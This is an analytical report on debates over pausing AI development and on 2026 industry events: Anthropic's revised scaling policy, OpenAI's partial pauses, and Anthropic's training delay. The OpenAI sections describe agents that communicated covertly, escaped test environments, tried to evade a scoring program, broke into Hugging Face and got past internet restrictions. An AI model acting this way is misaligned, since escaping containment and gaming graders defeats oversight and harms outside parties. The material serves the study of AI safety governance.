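One of Bostrom's critics uses an example to show how an average can mislead. Suppose someone could give 3 percent of humanity 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 percent now. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, an improvement by the simple calculation, but almost everyone would consider it monstrous. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only what happens to life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the results are the same.

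Häggström thinks consent is essential, but he admits that the medical rule doesn't transfer easily. A veto for every person would stop almost every large project, but without one, some people would have to live with a risk they had refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

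Under a rule like this, a company with a 5 percent risk would still have to ask for consent, even if the expected benefit were excellent. The rule needs an exception for negligible risks, since every driver slightly endangers strangers, but Häggström puts the current danger from AI in double-digit percentages. Even a vote would leave out children and expose people who voted no, so it would make the risk more legitimate but not voluntary.

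The best objection is that a halt also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone dying of cancer might accept a 20 percent risk for a chance of a cure, and a ban would take away that chance. But patients don't normally have a right to a treatment that could kill everyone else. And if causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, as some people think, then failing to provide a possible cure is different from exposing healthy people to a new lethal danger. Someone who rejects that distinction will find Bostrom's comparison much more persuasive.

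Bostrom says little about consent in the paper. In the debate, he said his analysis can help people make decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them, just as an analysis of the risks can help a patient choose. He also doubted that the actual decision would be fully legitimate. His doubt is probably realistic, but it doesn't give an executive the right to decide for everyone.

### Who must prove what

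Häggström wants AI developers to show convincingly that the danger is small before they release a model, because they create the danger and have the best access to the evidence. He argues that their safety tests can't yet show this, since no test can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might deceive its testers.

Bostrom doesn't think either side should win by default, because people also die without superintelligence. He worries that a temporary pause could become permanent if there were always some reason to say "not today". A demand for proof could have the same effect, because it may never be possible to prove that a superintelligence is safe.

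Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, supports caution for a different reason. Sharks and horseshoe crabs have survived for hundreds of millions of years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already endanger themselves. Klotz concludes that there is a duty of caution because the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven. The history of sharks is weak evidence about how likely AI is to kill anyone, but it fairly challenges the assumption that more intelligence must be good for survival.

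Placing the burden of proof on developers seems right as long as waiting is likely to reduce the risk. An unnecessary delay would be terrible for the people who died during it, but it could still be ended, whereas nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The standard should be strong evidence that the risk is low, because requiring absolute proof would amount to a permanent ban.

Even that standard would be hard to apply, because informed people disagree enormously about the risk, which is the most important number in the calculation. Häggström reports that Amodei put it at 10 to 25 percent in 2023, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to build immediately if it starts at 5 percent and to wait more than 15 years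 if it starts at 95 percent.

Nobody can check these estimates against experience, as an insurer checks accident rates, because human extinction could happen only once. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report dated the following year still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The physicists could calculate from known laws how heat would spread through air, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

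To deal with this uncertainty, Bostrom proposes that developers follow a rule instead of setting a date, launching sooner if a system keeps passing safety tests and later if it fails. In his model, however, a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes any single test 80 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a system that is almost certain to cause disaster, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

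## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company, to settle in advance how it would respond if its models became dangerous. In it, the company promised to pause if safeguards fell behind the models. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 and had never paused under it.

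### The race to the top

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the frontier could make the whole industry safer. The "race to the top" for recruits is part of this theory. Amodei also expects such a company to publish safety methods that others can adopt and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that he is not arguing for rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

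He responds to the worry that leading also accelerates the field by pointing out that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But a company that has to stay near the front can be only so cautious, and his theory doesn't establish where that limit is.

Anthropic (2026) says it hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would force its own staff to finish safeguards before launching a model, and would encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade governments to act.

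### The rules and their exceptions

Under the original policy, if a model gained certain abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more about such models.

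Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The commitment always had an exception for competition, but it was very narrow at first. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | Exception or addition |
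|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | If safeguards lagged behind its models | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | If it lacked adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards | No general promise left to make exceptions to |
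| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0 | It remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.4 (July 2026, still in force in December) | As in 3.0 | It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

To use the 2024 exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate.

The old rules led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including classifiers that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It justified the change by saying that the dangers in question didn't depend much on an employee stealing a model.

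### What could still require a delay

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and set public goals for safety in a "roadmap". It recommends the stronger measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

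In an appendix to its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to delaying in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own protections were as good.

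This leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless rival is close behind. It also leaves out many dangerous models, because a model counts as highly capable only if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help someone design a new biological weapon but met neither condition would not trigger a delay under the appendix.

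*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing to investors in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to show that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor the developer's own chief executive could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises only to work toward this, through security research, detailed records of its AI development, alignment tests and outside review.

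Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the policy probably doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything at present. Anthropic can still choose to delay, as it did when it paused the general release of new frontier models that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

The current policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals. If it goes ahead largely because they are creating similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must both approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

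### Whether stopping alone makes things worse

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the required pause might have been very long. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models from theft by governments. He saw no way to do that within about two years except by halting development, potentially for years, or by putting so much into security that development would effectively halt anyway. The research organization RAND considers the highest level of such security "currently not possible", even for a company willing to pay for it.

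This reasoning justifies continuing only if rivals are close, Anthropic's caution makes a real difference, and its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic built it and a 20 percent chance if anyone else did. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall risk is about 17 percent with Anthropic in the race and 20 percent without it. But Anthropic's presence may also speed up the race, which leaves every company less time for safety. If that raises every company's risk by more than a fifth, the world is safer without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example also persuades rivals to cut their risk from 20 to 18 percent, that threshold rises from a fifth to about three-tenths.

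The evidence that rivals are close is strong, but it is less clear how much difference Anthropic's caution makes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required something like them. Karnofsky believes the policy gave Anthropic much better defenses against misuse than it would otherwise have had, though he isn't sure they were worth all the effort. But one critic of the new policy pointed out that caution isn't permanent, and that a company that drops its restraints whenever a careless rival gets close is, at that point, not much more careful than the rival.

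Anthropic's case is weakest on how the company has affected the pace of the race. Several people recall Anthropic employees telling them in its early years that it would not push the frontier forward, but by early 2026 its Claude models were among the most capable in the world. A pause now could keep Anthropic from speeding up the race further, though it could not undo the acceleration so far.

A company could also stop training frontier models without closing, as Irving points out. Its research would become less relevant only gradually, so Anthropic's argument is much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several months.

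Karnofsky objects even to a short pause on political grounds. He expects that if Anthropic stopped and tried to raise the alarm today, it would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He compares the situation to a game in which the winning player can most credibly offer a draw. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. Neither side can point to a frontier company that has tried a long pause, but people usually take a warning more seriously when the person giving it sacrifices a great deal to do so.

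### The temptation not to declare danger

The other reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deceive itself. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could shut down development for years, everyone involved had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky writes that staff would have constantly had to argue that their models were below the thresholds or that their safeguards were good enough, to avoid consequences he considered dire for Anthropic and the world.

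This temptation is especially dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic found it usually was. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

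Two weeks before it withdrew the promise, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, the company would have had to make a formal case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It decided that the model fell short of this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that this level of ability was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. To its credit, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Nobody has shown that the consequences of crossing the threshold affected the decision, but outsiders had no good way to check.

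In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. This fits Karnofsky's theory, since crossing the threshold no longer meant stopping. But it is only one case, and Anthropic made the announcement in a stock market filing, where companies have legal reasons to be frank.

Outside review can also correct for a biased judge, without removing the penalty. Restaurants have a reason to overlook their own hygiene problems, so cities send inspectors and still close dirty kitchens. Anthropic accepts the principle, since it recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. For now, it requires outside review of its own Risk Reports only if they cover highly capable models and leave out significant information, or if the trust asks for it. The incentive problem is therefore a good argument against letting a company decide alone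 when it must pause, but not against the pause itself.

### Who had relied on the promise

Many people outside Anthropic thought the company had broken its word. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Others say the promise helped Anthropic recruit people worried about AI, dismiss its critics, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate.

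Karnofsky says in his defense that he never saw the policy as a promise to stop even if other developers continued. In 2023 he helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea behind such policies, and METR's introduction to them suggested an exception if less careful developers were rushing ahead. In a later report on if-then commitments, he wrote that companies would delay development "if needed", but also proposed that they could stop complying if a rival who ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. He mainly hoped that voluntary rules would lead to regulation. He now wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, and says he has seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of it.

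His own record is consistent, as Habryka acknowledges. But employees and the public could rely only on what Anthropic published and what its staff told them. In 2023 the published exception covered only an extreme emergency, not ordinary competition. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of a document the company could always revise, but a strange defense of a commitment, because the critics' concern was that Anthropic would move the lines when it reached them.

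Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gives a more convincing answer. He thinks the new policy is better, but accepts that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the old promises sound much firmer than they should have. He calls this poor judgment that deserves criticism.

Someone can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it. If Anthropic is correct that pausing alone would make the public less safe, keeping the promise would have hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling, also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right. But Anthropic decided for itself that its reasons for breaking the promise were good enough, and it stood to gain billions of dollars from continuing. It therefore owed people early notice, a full explanation and an admission that it had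 misled them.

Anthropic gave some notice, since it changed the policy before reaching the point where it would have had to stop. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for this but maintains that it broke important promises. The notice could have come earlier, though. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky, who was advising the company on the policy, began pushing for the change the following month. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published that May, still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could have stopped describing the commitment so firmly while Karnofsky was arguing for its removal, even though a company can't announce every idea its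 staff are debating.

In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic who had listed the change among reasons to distrust Anthropic. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting regulation and strictly filtering questions about biology. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic cares about safety. They are weaker evidence that it will keep its promises, because in each case the company did what it thought best at the time, and a promise matters when the company would rather do something else.

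### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could admit that it would not pause, which they consider the best option. They already thought a pause unlikely, so they believe little was lost. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, as well as those it releases.

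They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their rules without becoming more open in return. Chris Painter of METR worries that if there is no fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually without anyone raising an alarm.

Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, for example a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of ability. If the problem is that no company can stop alone, they say, Anthropic should push harder for laws that would stop everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to propose policies on the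 speed of AI research as well as on the release of dangerous models.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its new public goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. But Anthropic already expected to reach this goal when it chose it, and the goal did not require it to slow down. Meeting such goals shows little about what Anthropic would do if safety and speed conflicted.

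### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies' rules on stopping were no firmer. In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published scores of 8 to 35 percent for twelve companies' frameworks. One of the most common gaps was that companies had not specified the level of ability at which they would pause development. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe the company could not prevent, but this promise would no longer cover a model once a competitor had one like it.

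A promise with this kind of exception can still restrain a company that is far ahead, because it could stop for a while without losing the lead. It can also work between rivals who would all prefer to slow down, if each agrees to stop as long as the others do. But each company has to know what the others are doing, and Karnofsky admits it is very hard for Anthropic to find out how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. One careless company would also free all the others from the promise. If Anthropic had four close rivals, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four were.

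Anthropic describes a close race among companies that cannot check on one another, and in that kind of race a promise to pause restrains almost nobody. The old policy did restrain Anthropic in smaller ways. It made the company build safeguards that were within its means, and removing the promise took about a year of internal work, which is more friction than a press release would have created. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time and seriously hurts itself by doing so.

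## Developers that slowed down alone in 2026

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their work in 2026 without a deal with their rivals, though the slowdowns were short and partial. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, arguing that a company that stopped alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. OpenAI held back part of its training in the summer, after its AI agents attacked another company, and suspended work on its most capable models for four weeks in the fall. Anthropic then postponed the main training run of its next model.

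### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They escaped their test environment, reached the internet and tried to evade the program that was scoring them. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

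Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. There were other failures of this kind, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments within three weeks.

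OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened their training environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but went ahead with smaller runs, partly to gather evidence about how the models behaved before starting the large one.

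The attack exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which covered the work the company considered most dangerous but not every test or training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model that summer. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert indicates a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

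OpenAI learned a good deal from this failure, much as Barak had predicted developers would. But it learned after its agents had harmed another company, and that company, not OpenAI, stopped the attack. A developer that waits for accidents before slowing down depends on somebody noticing them and on their being small enough to survive.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's next slowdown began with a test result. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and sets capability thresholds for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks. "High" is the lower threshold and "Critical" the upper one. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

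- find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a general goal

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It had rated all its earlier models High at most. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of tests and advice from experts. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

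In February, Anthropic had been similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the model fell short of the company's research threshold. OpenAI treated its uncertainty as reason enough to act, which is the safer rule when tests are ambiguous. Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

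OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. It first introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, tighter limits on access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft of the model. It then paused the internal work that didn't yet meet them. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because it gave researchers time to study the model before others resumed improving it.

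On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and planned a restricted release. By September 11, it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use led OpenAI to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to save computing power for existing ones.

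### Whether a partial stop was enough

Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The April 2025 version of the framework was stricter than this suggests, since it required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

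OpenAI has a reasonable case that it complied. Such a rule is meant to prevent a dangerous model from doing harm while its developer is still working on it. Stopping work that already takes place under strong controls adds little protection, and some of that work may be needed to test the safeguards. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold.

However, OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, so it was still working on them after August 7. By the stricter rule, it could continue in the meantime only if the short list of controls it published that day counted as a full specification for a Critical model, which is a generous reading. OpenAI met the looser requirement that Axios described but probably did not meet the stricter one.

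The stricter rule also has a weakness, because a company that must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards can end the halt by writing the specification, whether or not the safeguards work. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what counted as adequate and judged whether it had complied. In August it acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the current framework, and promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. The revision might close the gap, or it might replace a rule that OpenAI had trouble following with one that matched what it was already doing.

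### The September pause

On September 20 an internal OpenAI research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to end the run by hand.

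OpenAI's new safeguards had worked in one respect, because this time the company caught its own model, and quickly. But stopping it took much longer than the 30 minutes the company had allowed in August for ruling out a false alarm. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's report on the pause, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, and the model had tried to escape even though its training already penalized such behavior.

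On September 25 OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any internal use of them with tools. It announced this hours after disclosing that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. ChatGPT and the service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models ran as normal. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened and planned to start a new one with more alignment training.

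OpenAI resumed training four weeks later, on October 23. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company built an offline environment with several layers of isolation and used its strongest models to attack it. These models found ways to break out of isolated systems, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in widely used software.

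This was better evidence than a review on paper, because OpenAI tried hard to defeat its own defenses. It mainly shows that today's models would find it harder to escape. A future model may find a weakness that earlier models missed, and keeping a model offline doesn't make it less inclined to escape. In August OpenAI had said that it wanted both better safeguards and more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. Containment tests can help with the safeguards, but they don't provide evidence of alignment.

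### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that training these models would require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was prepared to postpone the run further if needed.

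Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research and development continued.

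Earlier that year, according to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of test environments run by outside partners and reached real systems. It responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, freezing some of its reinforcement learning environments and pausing nonessential training. Even if no incident caused the November delay, Anthropic had recent reasons to doubt its safeguards, though it still deserves credit for not waiting for another failure.

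Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up half its lead. The delay could also cost it sales if customers moved to a rival's newer model.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead would be so outrageous that an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a delay that happened to fit the company's schedule. Anthropic would be more convincing if it published how much computing power it used for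 each kind of work before and during the delay.

### Why six weeks might gain only three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might transform the world, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low, but it is still far shorter than the six weeks that Amodei called substantial.

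The group used a computer model of how AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Forecasters can run such a model with and without a policy and compare when each run reaches milestones, such as AI that can do all the work of AI research. Many inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the group reports the median.

The estimate is so low because only the training run is delayed. Researchers keep looking for better methods, with help from the models they already have, and can use whatever they find when the run starts in January. They lose the extra help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If, to use an invented number, it would have made their research 6 percent faster, six weeks without it would set them back 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much better researcher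 than the old one, or if the delay left the company without something that only a large training run could provide.

For the same reason, the forecasters think more highly of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei presents this wait as an experiment and a first step toward a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

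A wait of this kind applies again with every new AI model, and each wait delays progress more as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, kept throughout that period, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

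Gould and Bostock point out that these delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, comparing Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometers per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop but offers to slow to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

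Nobody has been able to check the model behind these forecasts against a real slowdown, and the forecasts may leave out some effects. If many of the 100 or more people whom Anthropic moved had been doing capabilities research, moving them could slow progress more than delaying the training run. But the forecasters argue convincingly that a company that postpones one training run and keeps doing research will lose far less than six weeks of progress.

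Amodei's claim can also be right, because he was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in a close race, while the forecasters were estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Neither figure measures whether the delay achieved its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But neither six weeks nor three days will make much difference if Anthropic needs years to learn how to align far more capable models, as Lifland expects.

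### How the slowdowns compare

| | What triggered it | What stopped | What went on | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents attacked outside systems | Some research use of frontier models; two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | "Great cost and delays" to research; monitoring that takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers |
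| OpenAI, from August 7 | Tests could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Work on Astra that met them | Delays while work moved to more secure systems |
| OpenAI, September 25 to October 23 | A model got past internet restrictions and the automatic shutdown failed | Training, testing and internal tool use of the most capable models | ChatGPT and services for businesses | Four weeks; one abandoned training run |
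| Anthropic, November to January | No specific incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and development | At least six weeks; more than 100 staff moved |

In every case, the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe to do so. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra, and Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, but neither gave anyone else the power to keep a pause in place. The White House was not asking them to stop either. Condon reports that President Trump, speaking to reporters about AI in September, said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

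Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified when it could be restarted. Without such rules, a company under pressure to resume can do so on whatever evidence it has when it is no longer willing to wait.

An episode earlier in 2026 shows that an outsider can make this decision, though not necessarily well. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The restrictions ended in stages, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. The government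 made the final decision, and the restart depended on that filter. But outside judges need clear standards of evidence as much as companies do, and the government published neither its order nor any specific finding of danger. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor and already known.

None of these slowdowns appears to have ruined the company. Within weeks of holding back work on Astra, OpenAI had more demand for the model than it could serve. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It had just raised $81 billion, the largest stock offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These cases are evidence against the claim that a leading company cannot stop for even a few weeks without serious harm to its business, at least if it can keep selling the models it already has. They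 are weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause, during which rivals could release several better models.

Anthropic may also have given up less of its lead by delaying when it did, because its closest rival, OpenAI, had just lost time too. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for a total of about six weeks since July, and another commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that the two companies had slowed by similar amounts. By then the heads of both companies had also called for a joint slowdown, although neither had made its own pause depend on the other's.

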